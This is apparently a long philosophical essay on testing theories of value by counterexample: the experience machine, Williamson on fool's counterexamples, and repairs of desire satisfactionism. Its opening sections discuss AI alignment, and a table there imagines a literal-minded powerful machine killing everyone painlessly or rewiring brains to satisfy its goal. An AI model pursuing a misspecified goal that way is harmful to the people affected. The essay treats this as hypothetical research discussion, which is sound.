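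Cross and colleagues studied how closely an AI's values have to match human ones. In one of their examples, a railway junction has two switches and so four possible settings. An AI agrees with its owners about three of them but gives its highest rating to the fourth, which makes two trains crash. They also consider worlds that vary continuously, and training that makes the AI's ratings match human ratings almost everywhere. However strict the training is, some disastrous goals will still pass. Such a goal matches human values except in a tiny region around the worst possible outcome, which the AI ranks highest.

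That result doesn't show that training is likely to produce such a goal. Cross and colleagues call their construction "not particularly natural" and expect that strict training would usually lead to good values. Estimating the risk would require knowing which goals training tends to produce. They considered assuming that training favours simple goals, but which goals count as simple depends on the programming language chosen.

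All these results also assume that the AI optimises without limit. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of honesty may behave almost like an honest one as long as it doesn't push its idea to extremes. Cross and colleagues suggest research into systems that avoid such extremes, such as quantilizers, which choose from among the best few per cent of actions instead of always taking the one that looks best.

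### What "complexity" tells a searcher

Yudkowsky wrote *Say Not "Complexity"* (2007) a few months before his attack on one-line goals, and the two essays seem to conflict. He describes asking a young programmer called Marcello how an AI could work out for itself how to solve a Rubik's Cube. Marcello began to say that the AI would need complexity to do one thing and complexity to do another. Yudkowsky told him not to use the word, because it "doesn't concentrate your probability mass". A useful idea makes some possibilities much more likely than others. Calling a machine complex doesn't do this, because a vast number of machines are complex and hardly any of them can solve a Rubik's Cube. They later agreed to say "magic" whenever they didn't understand how something worked, as a reminder that they still had to find out.

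The same is true of theories of value. With twenty candidate goods there are 1,048,575 possible lists, of which 20 have only one entry. Learning that the true list has more than one entry rules out only those 20 and doesn't help anyone decide which of the remaining 1,048,555 to try.

The third commenter in the 2016 thread replied that ruling out a tempting group of theories can still help, because people don't divide their time evenly between a million lists. If a philosopher would otherwise spend nine tenths of her career on the 20 shortest, knowing that they are all false would free that time. The reply is correct, but the benefit depends on her actually knowing that they are false.

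Yudkowsky's two essays are consistent, because *Complexity and Intelligence* distinguishes "complexity" as an impressive but vague word from Kolmogorov complexity, which has an exact definition. "Human values have high Kolmogorov complexity" is a definite claim about the length of a description and could be false, whereas "the theory needs more complexity" doesn't specify what to add.

### Asking for a specific failure

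One LessWrong commenter thought that before critics dismiss a proposed AI goal as too simple, they should describe a small artificial world in which an agent that follows the goal clearly misbehaves, and write the program if anyone disputes the result. Physicists could improve on Newton's theory because they had observations that it got wrong. Someone who adds complexity without knowing what is wrong with the simple theory will probably add the wrong sort. The commenter also warned that a problem can look hard only because people are using the wrong concepts, and that anyone who has decided it must be hard is less likely to look for better ones.

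Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, come fairly close to meeting this demand, though without any programs. They imagine a "Golem Genie" with almost unlimited power, which will enforce whatever moral theory it is given with complete literalness. They then consider what would happen if an equally powerful machine followed several well-known theories:

| Goal | What the machine might do |
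|---|---|
| Maximise pleasure | Fill the universe with tiny minds that repeat one very pleasant experience |
| Minimise human suffering | Kill everyone painlessly |
| Satisfy as many human desires as possible | Alter people's brains so that they want only to lie quietly on the ground |

The cases take only a few sentences each to describe, and they reveal different mistakes. If an AI's goal is to minimise suffering, nothing in that goal requires anyone to be left alive. An AI that satisfies desires fails because its goal doesn't distinguish between giving people what they want and changing what they want. Someone who had rejected all three goals as too simple would not have learned this. After finding the problem with satisfying desires, Muehlhauser and Helm still ended by recommending theories based on what people would want under ideal conditions.

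They admit that nobody can predict exactly what such a machine would do, and a committed hedonist may welcome the universe of tiny happy minds. Neth's example of happiness and beauty is closer to what the commenter asked for, since anyone can check the arithmetic. But demanding a working program every time would be excessive, since Ross needed only a few sentences to describe his two universes.

### Nagel's distrust of elegance

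The best-known philosophical statement of distrust in simple theories is in Thomas Nagel's preface to *Mortal Questions* (1979). Nagel writes that simplicity and elegance are never reasons to think a philosophical theory true, and are "usually grounds for thinking it false". He trusts problems more than solutions and intuitions more than arguments. If an apparently unanswerable argument leads to a conclusion that seems unacceptable, he thinks one should assume the argument contains a hidden mistake, though he allows that one may also have misidentified the source of the intuition.

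He connects these views with the idea that philosophy has to convince people, and that people can't believe things at will. This explains why he resists arguments that nobody can bring themselves to accept, but not why an elegant theory should be more likely to be false than a clumsy one.

A possible explanation is that philosophers are more forgiving of elegant theories. A clumsy theory may have to fit many cases before anyone will publish it, while an elegant one may need to fit fewer. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of true published theories and 80% of false ones are elegant. Learning that a published theory is elegant should then halve one's odds that it is true. This justifies some extra doubt, but someone who had given the theory an even chance of being true would still give it one chance in three.

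Nagel expects elegant theories to be false, but he thinks it is worth finding out how they fail. The Dublin Review of Books' *problems problems* quotes another passage from *Mortal Questions*, in which he suggests that the deepest philosophical problems may have no solutions. In that case, he writes, any insight we gain depends partly on understanding why each attempt at a solution fails. He adds that this is why people still study Plato and Berkeley, although nobody accepts their views.

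### When a test is worth the cost

A theory is worth testing if

pV + (1 − p)F > C,

where p is the chance that the theory succeeds, V is the value of success, F is the value of what one would learn from a failure, and C is the cost, including whatever else one could have done with the time. All three values need the same unit, and hours of work will do.

A reader of *Fake Utility Functions* recommended trying to reduce one's own morality to as few values as possible, then looking closely at where the short version goes wrong. The short version was never complete, but the exercise was useful because the reader often found that their existing morality needed to change.

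Suppose a student who has never studied hedonism gives it a one in fifty chance of being right. She thinks that finding the right theory would save her 500 hours of further searching, and that a clear failure would save her three hours by showing her what a better theory has to include. The test will take four hours. An AI researcher, by contrast, receives 300 one-line goals a year from strangers. By the last of them, the researcher has seen the usual mistakes many times and expects to learn very little from another. These numbers are invented to illustrate the rule.

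| | Student testing hedonism | Researcher with the 300th goal |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (p) | 1 in 50 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Value of success (V) | 500 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Value of a failure (F) | 3 hours | 0.1 hours |
| Expected benefit | 12.9 hours | 0.2 hours |
| Cost (C) | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| Decision | Test it | Skip it |

The student should test hedonism even if she thinks she has greatly overestimated its chance of success, because the test is worth an afternoon as long as that chance is better than about 1 in 500. The argument from evolution would give her reason to skip the test only if it made her almost certain that hedonism is false, which is unlikely if her target is normative.

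The researcher can reasonably leave the 300th goal unread, but she hasn't shown that anything is wrong with it, and shouldn't tell its author that she has. Her estimates could also be out of date. She can check them by picking three of the year's proposals at random and spending an hour on each. If one fails in a way she hasn't seen before, she has been underestimating what she could learn from the rest.

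## Testing a theory by counterexample

Testing hedonism is useful only if the tester knows what would count as a mistake in it. A theory of value can go wrong in at least five ways.

The easiest flaw to prove in a theory is a contradiction. Suppose a theory counts one outcome as better than another whenever most people prefer it. From best to worst, Ann ranks three outcomes A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Cara ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whatever the outcomes are, the theory therefore implies that A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A, which is impossible if "better than" is transitive, as "taller than" is.

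Critics more often look for a false verdict, as Ross did with his two universes. A theory can also conflict with a general principle that people trust more than the theory. For example, a theory might give a stranger's pain less weight the further away the stranger is. This would match many people's reactions to charity appeals, but few of them would accept that pain becomes less bad with distance.

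A theory can also be at fault for leaving a question unanswered. Without its weights, the five-value theory doesn't determine whether a year of study is better than a year with friends. Such a gap counts against a theory only if its supporters expect it to settle the question, and Ross deliberately left such choices to judgement.

A theory can also give the right verdict for the wrong reason, and this fault is easy to miss. If only human pleasure and pain matter, kicking a dog is bad only because it upsets people, such as the dog's owner. Most people agree that it is bad, but mainly because it hurts the dog. A critic can expose the mistake by supposing that the dog is a stray and nobody sees the kick. The theory then gives the wrong verdict as well, because it implies that the kick does no harm.

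### Nozick's machine, step by step

Nozick's experience machine is the best-known test of hedonism. In his 1974 story, neuropsychologists can give people any experience they want by stimulating their brains. Someone floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain feels as if they are writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick asked whether readers would plug in for life, and expected most to refuse. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, an incomplete list names 28 scholars who wrote that the case refutes hedonism and similar theories.

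The first step is to derive a verdict about the case from the theory. Hedonism about well-being claims that only pleasure is good for us, so the verdict must be about what is good for the person choosing. To conclude that plugging in is better for us, we also have to assume that the machine works, that life in it is more pleasant than life outside, and that the user is still the same person after plugging in. If plugging in is not better for us, the mistake could be in hedonism or in one of these assumptions.

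Ben Bramble suggested that the experience machine might replace the user's consciousness with a different one, in which case refusing to plug in is refusing to die. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the story takes the user's survival for granted. Nozick also let everyone else plug in, so that readers would not refuse in order to look after other people.

The test also requires an inference from what people choose to what is good for them. Most people might care about reality even if it has no value, so their refusal does not prove hedonism false. The encyclopedia therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, namely that so many people care about reality for its own sake because it is good for them. A better explanation of the refusals would weaken the argument.

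The next step is to change one factor at a time. Life in Nozick's machine is unreal, but it also differs from ordinary life in pleasure, familiarity, risk and company. Roger Crisp and Eden Lin therefore compare two lives that feel exactly the same, one lived in the world and one in a machine. Hedonism implies that these lives are equally good. If the real one seems better, the difference can't be due to how the lives feel.

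If a person's real life were nothing but pain and loneliness, with no hope of improvement, most people would probably advise them to plug in. This advice shows that pleasure and pain can outweigh contact with reality, which a pluralist can accept. We can use an extreme case like this to judge roughly how much a good matters, but to find out whether contact with reality matters at all, we need a case where the real life and the plugged-in life are equally pleasant.

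### Starting inside the machine

*Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) recommends finding out what people are responding to by changing only the details that are supposed to be irrelevant. If the verdict changes, it depended on one of them. Weijers imagines a philosopher at a conference who learns that she has been in an experience machine all along. She takes a pill that returns her to reality and finds it slightly duller than the life she knew. Nearly all her friends and family are either in experience machines themselves or don't exist in reality. Her father is there, but he isn't really the man she knows as Dad. Another pill would take her back and erase her memory of the trip. Weijers found that far more people chose the machine when the story started with the person already in it.

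He blames status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. In one experiment, researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar and then offered to exchange it, and only about 10% accepted. In another, electricity customers chose between six combinations of price and reliability. Among both those with the more expensive, reliable service and those with the cheaper service, about 60% preferred the option labelled as their current one, and only 6% wanted what the other group had.

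De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested the reversed story on students. He told them that their whole life so far had taken place in a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. He told some students nothing about their real life, others that they were really in a maximum security prison, and others that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. He concluded that status quo bias explains the reactions to Nozick's original story, and that those reactions are not evidence that people value contact with reality. In a later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he also mentions risk aversion.

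In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014), Weijers tried to design a version of the thought experiment with less bias in either direction. He asked people to choose for a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine without knowing it and had nearly all his best experiences there. Boris must stay permanently in either the machine or reality, and will forget that he chose. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, kept most of this story but made Boris's two possible lives equally happy.

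The most recent figures come from *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018). Weijers gave some American adults a tidied-up version of Nozick's story, and gave others the same story but added that their family and friends had already moved into their own machines. The table combines these results with De Brigard's percentages, as The Chronicle of Higher Education reported them.

| Researcher | Situation | People asked | Chose the machine |
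|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 2014 | Nozick's original story | 79 | 16% |
| De Brigard | Already inside, real life unknown | 24 | 46% |
| De Brigard | Already inside, real life in prison | 24 | 87% |
| De Brigard | Already inside, real life in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers, 2014 | Boris, machine far more pleasant | 82 | 54.5% |
| Rowland | Boris, both lives equally pleasant | 81 | 10% |
| Weijers, 2018 | Tidied-up version of Nozick's story | 140 | 42% |
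| Weijers, 2018 | The same, with family and friends in machines | 101 | 68% |

### How much of the refutation survives

De Brigard's groups were so small that a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so the difference between his first and third groups means very little. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that only 13% chose reality in the reversed story, but that figure comes from the prison version, in which reality was dreadful.

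Rowland points out that reversing the story doesn't remove status quo bias, because life in the machine is now the status quo. If attachment to one's present life were the whole explanation, most of De Brigard's students would have chosen to stay in the machine. But about half of those who knew nothing about their real life chose to leave. They may have valued reality or just been curious.

Weijers's later figures also show that status quo bias explains only part of the reaction to Nozick's story. The share of people choosing the experience machine was about 40 percentage points higher for the story about Boris than for the original. Of that increase, 16 points came from removing distracting details, 12 from having people choose for a stranger, and 12 from neutralising the status quo.

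The distracting details affect people's answers. About a third of the people who refused Nozick's original machine rejected something the story stipulates, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Another 9% disliked having to come out every two years, as Nozick's first version requires. Weijers also discounted people who found the machine scary or unnatural, but the encyclopedia calls this unfair, since artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing.

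None of this makes hedonism more plausible. Someone can think that pleasure and reality are both good and still send Boris to the machine, where he will be much happier. Rowland thinks many people hold this view, because it explains why De Brigard's students found Monaco so much more attractive than prison. A 2018 article, *Experience machines, conflicting intuitions and the bipartite characterization of well-being*, similarly suggests that people answer by weighing trade-offs rather than by reporting what they think is valuable.

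Rowland's own experiment removes the trade-off, and 73 of his 81 participants chose the real life for Boris. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had apparently ticked the wrong box or believed the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The encyclopedia objects that participants couldn't answer, as a hedonist would, that the lives were equally good. Rowland replies that they had to explain their choice, and that only one of the 73 said it made no difference. People who saw no difference should also have ticked the two boxes about equally often.

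A more serious objection is that people in Rowland's version give up no pleasure by choosing the real life. Even someone who is 95% sure of hedonism should therefore choose it, in case reality has some value. An experimenter could test for this by making the machine 1% more pleasant, then 5%, then 20%, and seeing when people switch to it. Those who were only hedging should switch early.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer also object that, in comparisons of this kind, we may admire the real life more because the person living it can help others, even if it is no better for that person. Rowland told participants to ignore the effects on other people, but some may have failed to do so.

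The 2018 results suggest that much of what people want from reality is the company of real people. Willingness to plug in rose by 26 points when family and friends had already gone. That is awkward for hedonists, because both versions of the machine offered improved copies of the same people, and a hedonist should find a pleasant copy just as good as the original.

Nozick's original story is therefore much weaker evidence than the 28 scholars believed. The equal-pleasure comparison has held up better. Hedonism implies that reality has no value of its own, so even a slight preference for the real Boris is a problem for it, if the preference is sound. A hedonist can reply that people are hedging or confusing well-being with virtue. Until an experiment distinguishes between these explanations, the comparison counts against hedonism but doesn't settle the matter.

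### One strike and out

In *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, a draft chapter of his 2024 book *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, Williamson (2023) criticises abandoning a theory because of a single case. He borrows the term "error-fragile" from Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg for methods in which one mistaken verdict can permanently eliminate a true theory.

Suppose philosophers test a true theory against 30 verdicts, each of which has a 95% chance of being correct, independently of the others. The chance that all 30 are correct is

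0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21.

A rule that rejects a theory after one apparent counterexample would discard the true theory about 79% of the time. Even if the reliability of each verdict rose to 99%, the rule would still have a 26% chance of discarding it.

A more forgiving rule rejects fewer true theories but also fewer false ones. Suppose a rival theory gives the wrong answer in one case out of five, and every case has a yes-or-no answer. The theory's answer conflicts with the verdict when exactly one of the two is wrong, which happens in about 23% of cases.

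| Conflicts needed to reject a theory | True theory rejected | False theory kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 0.04% |
| 2 | 45% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 19% | 2% |
| 4 | 6% | 6% |

The best number depends on which mistake would be worse. Rejecting the true theory is a disaster if no one will ever look at it again, but people can be stricter if they can return to a theory later. Williamson notes that scientists often treat an apparent counterexample to an accepted theory as an anomaly, which they hope to explain eventually, until another theory accounts for it along with the rest of the data.

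In mathematics, a single proved counterexample is enough to refute a conjecture. The contradiction in the majority-preference theory is equally decisive, provided that "better than" works as we assumed. Most objections to theories of value lack this certainty because they rely on verdicts about cases.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but Williamson worries most about errors that aren't. Philosophers usually notice when one colleague reacts oddly to a case. Williamson cites growing evidence that professional philosophers and lay people mostly agree about famous cases when researchers check that everyone has understood them. But people who agree can all be making the same mistake, just as scientists who repeat an experiment with a hidden flaw will keep getting the same wrong result.

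### Convincing false counterexamples

These shared mistakes often come from heuristics, as Williamson (2023) argues in *Heuristics*, another draft chapter. Heuristics are quick mental rules that work well enough in ordinary life, and we usually don't notice them. When such a rule fails, the result can look like a clear counterexample to a true theory. Williamson calls such cases "fool's counterexamples", after fool's gold.

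One of his rules is "small changes don't matter". If a story says that Mary is in London, takes a step towards a man and slaps him, readers will assume that she is still in London when she slaps him. They are almost certainly right, though a step does occasionally take someone out of London. Applying the rule repeatedly leads to absurd results. Removing one grain from a heap seems to leave a heap, so removing grains one at a time should leave a heap even when only one grain remains.

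The same rule can lead to a bad objection to a theory of value. Suppose a theory says that a life is worth living only if it contains at least a certain amount of pleasure. A critic objects that one extra minute of pleasure couldn't make the difference between a life that is worth living and one that isn't. By the same reasoning, no number of extra minutes could make the difference. The theory may well be false, but this objection doesn't show that it is. Some arguments also use many small steps to reach the "repugnant conclusion" that a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, very happy one.

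Another rule is to weigh reasons separately and add them up. In Williamson's counterexample, a number is drawn at random from 1 to 12. One reliable informant says that it is 2, 4, 6 or 7, and another says that it is 7, 8, 10 or 12. Each report on its own makes the number 75% likely to be even, which is a good reason to bet on "even", but together they prove that the number is 7.

Goods may combine in equally surprising ways. Someone who scores the pleasure and the friendship in a life separately and adds up the scores will misjudge the life if one changes the value of the other. They might then blame the error on a theory such as Moore's, which allows for this interaction, rather than on their adding. Williamson gives discrimination as a practical example. A black woman may suffer more than the sum of what she would suffer for being black and for being a woman, so adding the two could leave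 her with too little compensation.

Williamson does not conclude that we should stop using cases. In his *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2026), he compares heuristics in philosophy to those in vision, which cause illusions without making us doubt everything we see. He adds, more hopefully, that if false counterexamples are common, philosophers may already have dismissed some theories that are both simple and true.

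A defender of a refuted theory can't just say that some heuristic must be responsible for the verdict against it, since anyone could say that about any theory. Williamson sets four demands, using the old theory that knowledge is justified true belief as his example. The defender has to identify the heuristic, give independent evidence that people use it, show that it produces that verdict, and explain why our words still refer to what the simple theory describes even though we often apply them differently.

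The hedonist's appeal to status quo bias meets the first two demands, since the bias has a name and the experiments with mugs and electricity are independent evidence for it. It meets the third only in part, because the bias can explain some of the refusals in Nozick's story but not why people prefer the real life for Boris when he has lived half his life in each place and would be equally happy in either. To meet the fourth, a hedonist would have to explain why "good for someone" refers only to pleasure when most people also apply it to other things.

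### Objections to Williamson

Daniel Greco, who reviewed the book, is broadly sympathetic. In *Biting Bullets*, he contrasts people who follow a simple principle wherever it leads with people who put more trust in judgements about particular cases. A utilitarian may accept that one should push a person in front of a trolley to save five others. Someone who rejects all moral principles never has to accept anything so unwelcome, but also has no principle to explain their judgements. Greco reads Williamson as arguing that a theory can explain our judgements only if it is rigid enough to conflict with some of them.

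Others were less convinced when Leiter linked to Greco's review on his philosophy blog in October 2025. One commenter, writing about language, argued that we normally recognise a mistake because it departs from what competent speakers do, so when nearly all competent speakers agree, a theory should explain their agreement rather than dismiss it as an error.

This objection is stronger for language than for value. How people use a word helps to determine what it means, so they can't all be wrong about it very often. But if moral realists are right, thinking something valuable doesn't make it so, and everyone could share the same mistake. The objection regains some force when a theory is meant to describe what people value, because the theory then has to include a lasting and nearly universal preference for real friends over pleasant copies, even if a heuristic causes it.

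Another commenter asked why we must choose between a simple theory and the verdicts that conflict with it. A geometer who doubts one of Euclid's assumptions but knows no alternative geometry can suspend judgement until she has worked one out. Someone who finds hedonism implausible and every list of goods arbitrary could do the same. That is a reasonable approach to belief, but people still have to make decisions in the meantime.

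Two commenters also complained that Williamson used to equate a person's evidence with what they know, so that it could not be false. He now speaks of "data", which can be false. The new term seems useful for testing theories of value, because if only true verdicts counted as evidence, a philosopher would first have to find out whether a verdict was true, which is often the point in dispute.

### Which verdicts deserve more weight

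Expertise offers limited protection against error. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported that the order in which professional philosophers read moral cases affected their judgements about as much as it affected other people's. For example, philosophers were more likely to treat pushing someone in front of a trolley as equivalent to diverting the trolley with a switch if they read about the pushing first. In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman reported that order still affected philosophers who claimed expertise on such cases, and philosophers who were asked to reflect before answering.

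These studies concern right action, but Guido Löhr found similar evidence about the experience machine in a 2018 study. Philosophers gave inconsistent answers to different versions of the story and were only slightly more consistent than lay people. Of those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the lay people had added something to the story or ignored part of it.

A verdict that changes with the order of the questions is poor evidence. One can check for this by putting the questions to different people in different orders. If nearly everyone gives the same answer in every order, the order isn't causing that answer. One can test for other influences in the same way, but only those one has thought of.

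Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, argues that we should give less weight to the kinds of intuition most open to bias and more weight to the rest. By an intuition he means something that seems true when we think about it, before we start reasoning. As a realist, he thinks we learn moral truths through intuition, but that intuition, like eyesight, can deceive us.

Huemer describes several sources of distortion. One is culture, since people in many societies have accepted slavery or infanticide, apparently without finding it wrong. Another is evolution. Natural selection usually favours accurate beliefs about facts, because an animal that knows where the predators are is more likely to survive. It does not favour accurate beliefs about value in the same way, because it favours the goals that lead to more descendants. That may be why people find it obvious that we owe much more to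 our own children than to other people's.

Evolution might also explain the reaction to Nozick's machine, since an animal content with pleasant illusions would soon starve. But this gives hedonists little support, because evolution also explains why we like pleasure, which draws animals towards food and mates. If such an explanation discredits the belief that reality is good, it should also cast some doubt on the belief that pleasure is good.

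Trusting general principles over particular cases doesn't eliminate bias either. Huemer mentions a principle of early set theory that still seems true to people who know it leads to contradictions. The principle that small changes don't matter also sounds sensible, but a thousand small changes can add up to a large one. A critic can't trace every verdict to its source, but can at least ask whether a known bias would have produced that verdict even if it were false.

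### What makes a refutation robust

Independent counterexamples reduce the risk of rejecting a theory because of mistaken verdicts. Suppose three verdicts conflict with a theory and each has a 20% chance of being mistaken. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three are mistaken is 0.8%. If one bias produced all three verdicts, the chance could be as high as 20%.

Shelly Kagan's story of the deceived businessman is a counterexample that adds less than it seems to. The businessman lives happily, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, but they are all deceiving him for their own gain. His life seems worse than that of a man who feels exactly the same and really has their love. This resembles the comparison between two equally pleasant lives inside and outside the experience machine, so a bias that affects one verdict could easily affect the other. Ross's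 two universes are more independent because they concern virtue instead of deception, but a tendency to confuse what we admire with what is good could also distort our verdict about them.

Agreement between different methods also protects against mistaken counterexamples. Williamson's example is the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. The usual counterexamples are cases of luck, as when a woman reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Williamson adds that we readily say animals and small children know things, though it seems out of place to ask whether their beliefs are justified. He also finds that the theory makes knowledge an oddly artificial category in simple mathematical models. A bias in our reactions to stopped clocks would not explain that result.

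The case against hedonism has less of this kind of support, because the methods give conflicting results. The strongest objections all rely on verdicts about imagined lives or worlds, while at least one general principle supports hedonism. Many people find it plausible that nothing can be good or bad for us if it never affects our experience, and they have to give up either this principle or their verdict about the businessman.

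A refutation is also more convincing if it explains where the theory goes wrong, because that explanation can be tested on new cases. If hedonism fails because people need contact with the real world as well as pleasure, they should be more willing to accept artificial pleasure that leaves this contact intact. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared the machine with a pill that makes people feel better without changing what they perceive. Only 29% of participants were willing to use the machine, but 53% were willing to take the pill. The result fits the prediction, although participants may also have preferred the pill because it was more familiar than floating in a tank.

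## Repairing a refuted theory without fitting errors

Someone who accepts a counterexample to a theory of value can often keep the theory by changing one part of it. The change may correct a real mistake or only make the theory agree with one more verdict, and it can be hard to tell which. Desire satisfactionism is a good example because philosophers have amended it so many times. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* begins with the simplest version of the theory, on which you benefit whenever something you want to be the case is the case.

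### Misinformed desires

Suppose a woman wants snow in the mountains, but only because she plans to ski there. She has to cancel her trip, and then it snows. The snow does her no good, so most desire theorists count only what people want for its own sake. Heathwood points out that this repair may leave out too much. A father who wants his son to get top marks may want them only as a means to something else, yet it still seems good for him when the report card shows them.

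The repair also doesn't handle desires based on ignorance. A man may want a slice of cherry pie for its own sake, unaware that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. The standard response, which goes back to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, is that what is good for you is getting what you would want if you knew and vividly appreciated all the facts.

This version is right about the pie but seems wrong about caviar. James Griffin thought he might want caviar if he fully appreciated its taste, but that giving it to him before he had acquired the taste would not benefit him. On Peter Railton's version, what is good for you is therefore what your fully informed self would want for you as you actually are. But your informed self might find your ignorance pathetic and wish you ill. We could require your informed self to want only what is good for you, but the theory would then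 explain what is good for you in terms of what is good for you.

*Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes a slippery slope. Once a theory starts excluding mistaken desires, it is hard to stop before reaching the desires of some sort of ideal observer.

One can also defend the theory without idealising anyone's desires, as Heathwood (2005) does in *The problem of defective desires*. The simple theory already implies that eating the pie is good in itself for the man but bad for him overall, because it frustrates his later desires not to feel sick and to go on a hike. Murphy (1999) similarly questions the consensus that desire theorists need to appeal to what people would want in hypothetical situations. Heathwood's reply seems right about the pie, and it has the advantage of not depending on a guess that the man would stop wanting pie if he knew about his allergy.

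### The stranger and the drug

Parfit (1984) gives another counterexample in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*. He imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit hearing about it. The simple theory implies that the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better, which he finds implausible. Philosophers call this person the stranger on the train, although Heathwood notes in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"* that the train appears only in an earlier part of *Reasons and Persons*.

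The reply about the pie doesn't work here, because the stranger's recovery has no bad effects on Parfit. His own repair, the Success Theory, counts only desires about one's own life. It excludes the desire about the stranger but still implies that deception is bad for people who want not to be deceived, even if they never find out.

It is hard to say which desires are about one's own life. Parfit considers an exile who can get no news of his children. If an avalanche kills one of them, the Success Theory implies that this isn't bad for the exile. But if their lives go badly because of mistakes he made in raising them, it is bad for him, because he wanted to be a successful parent. If the exile says that he wants to live the life of someone whose children do well, Parfit answers that this is not really a desire about his own life.

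Heathwood's counterexample is a sports fan who wants her team to win as much as she wants anything for herself. Her team's win seems good for her, but the Success Theory doesn't count it as a benefit. Another repair requires people to be aware that they have got what they wanted. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* defends a version on which a person benefits only if she both desires something and is aware of it. This gives plausible verdicts about the stranger and the fan, but it also implies that a husband's secret affair does his wife no harm if it never affects her experience, however much she wants him to be faithful. Hedonism has the same trouble with Kagan's deceived businessman. Heathwood writes that the problem raised by the stranger case still has no generally accepted solution, and that some philosophers accept that the stranger's recovery benefits Parfit.

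In Parfit's third case, which is about adding up desires, he offers you an addictive drug. Every morning you will wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and you will always have one at hand. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. Suppose the morning desire has a strength of 10 and your wish not to be an addict has a strength of 3. A theory that adds fulfilled desires and subtracts frustrated ones then implies that the drug improves your life by 7 every day.

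One repair is to ignore any desire that a person would prefer not to have. Parfit rejects this because someone in great pain strongly wants the pain to stop and would prefer not to have that desire. On his view, a sensation is painful only because the person wants not to be feeling it, so without the desire there would be no pain. The amended theory would therefore imply that great pain can't be bad for anyone. Another proposal gives weight only to desires that people want to have, but this excludes the desires of animals and of people who never think about their desires.

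Parfit prefers to count only global preferences, which are about a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer a life without the addiction, so the drug doesn't benefit you. This version also gives a plausible result when the choice is between fifty excellent years and an endless life barely worth living. Adding up fulfilled desires favours the endless life, whereas most people would probably prefer the fifty years. But animals have no preferences about their lives as a whole either, and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer question whether such preferences should always prevail over more particular ones.

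A more recent repair changes what counts as a desire. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes being disposed to try to get something from being genuinely attracted to it. An addict may seek the drug every morning without finding it at all appealing. If only genuine attraction counts, the injections needn't benefit the addict. The distinction also helps with people who sacrifice their own interests to do their duty. Those who do it grudgingly gain nothing, while those who wholeheartedly care about justice may benefit when justice is done. But the distinction doesn't help with the case of the stranger, because Parfit genuinely wants the stranger to recover.

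### Lakatos's classification

The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied repairs of this kind in mathematics. His *Proofs and Refutations* is a dialogue in which a teacher and students discuss a conjecture about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces:

corners − edges + faces = 2.

A cube fits, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4. One student changes the definition of a polyhedron to exclude the hollow cube, which Lakatos calls "monster-barring". Anyone can protect any theory this way, but they learn nothing from the counterexample.

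Another response is to list exceptions or to restrict the theorem to cases that seem safe, such as solids with no hollows or dents. The restricted theorem may be true, but it doesn't explain why the exceptions are exceptions, and it can leave out solids that fit the formula. An L-shaped block has a dent, but its 12 vertices, 18 edges and 8 faces still give 12 − 18 + 8 = 2.

Lakatos thinks the most fruitful response is to look for the step in the proof that failed. The teacher's proof removes one face and stretches the rest flat, as if it were made of rubber. The hollow cube can't be flattened this way because its inner and outer surfaces are not joined. Once the theorem includes the hidden assumption that the solid can be flattened, it excludes the hollow cube for a reason and covers the L-shaped block again. It also excludes a solid shaped like a picture frame, for which the sum is 0. A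 later counterexample exposes another hidden assumption, and the teacher adds that to the theorem too.

Theories of value rarely have proofs, but a critic derives a verdict from a theory in steps, and we can examine those steps as we would the steps of a proof. In the drug case, Parfit traced the verdict to the assumption that the value of a life is the sum of its fulfilled desires. Dropping that assumption also changed the verdict on the endless life. In the pie case, the theory needed no repair, because Heathwood found that the mistake was in the critic's argument, which moved from "bad overall" to "not good in itself".

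Sidgwick excluded benevolent desires for others as an exception, counting only what a person desires for himself. This stops the theory from implying that every sacrifice a person willingly makes is good for that person. But it also excludes what devoted parents desire for their children, and such parents seem to benefit when their children do well.

Parfit's answer to the exile resembles monster-barring, because it is hard to see how anyone could apply the phrase "really about one's own life" without first deciding what is good for the exile. Heathwood's notion of genuine attraction also changes the meaning of a word, but it has independent support in the work of the psychologist Kent Berridge, who has argued that wanting can occur without liking and that this helps to explain addiction. A new definition is much less suspicious if people can apply it to a case before they know which verdict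 would save the theory.

### Curves that pass through every point

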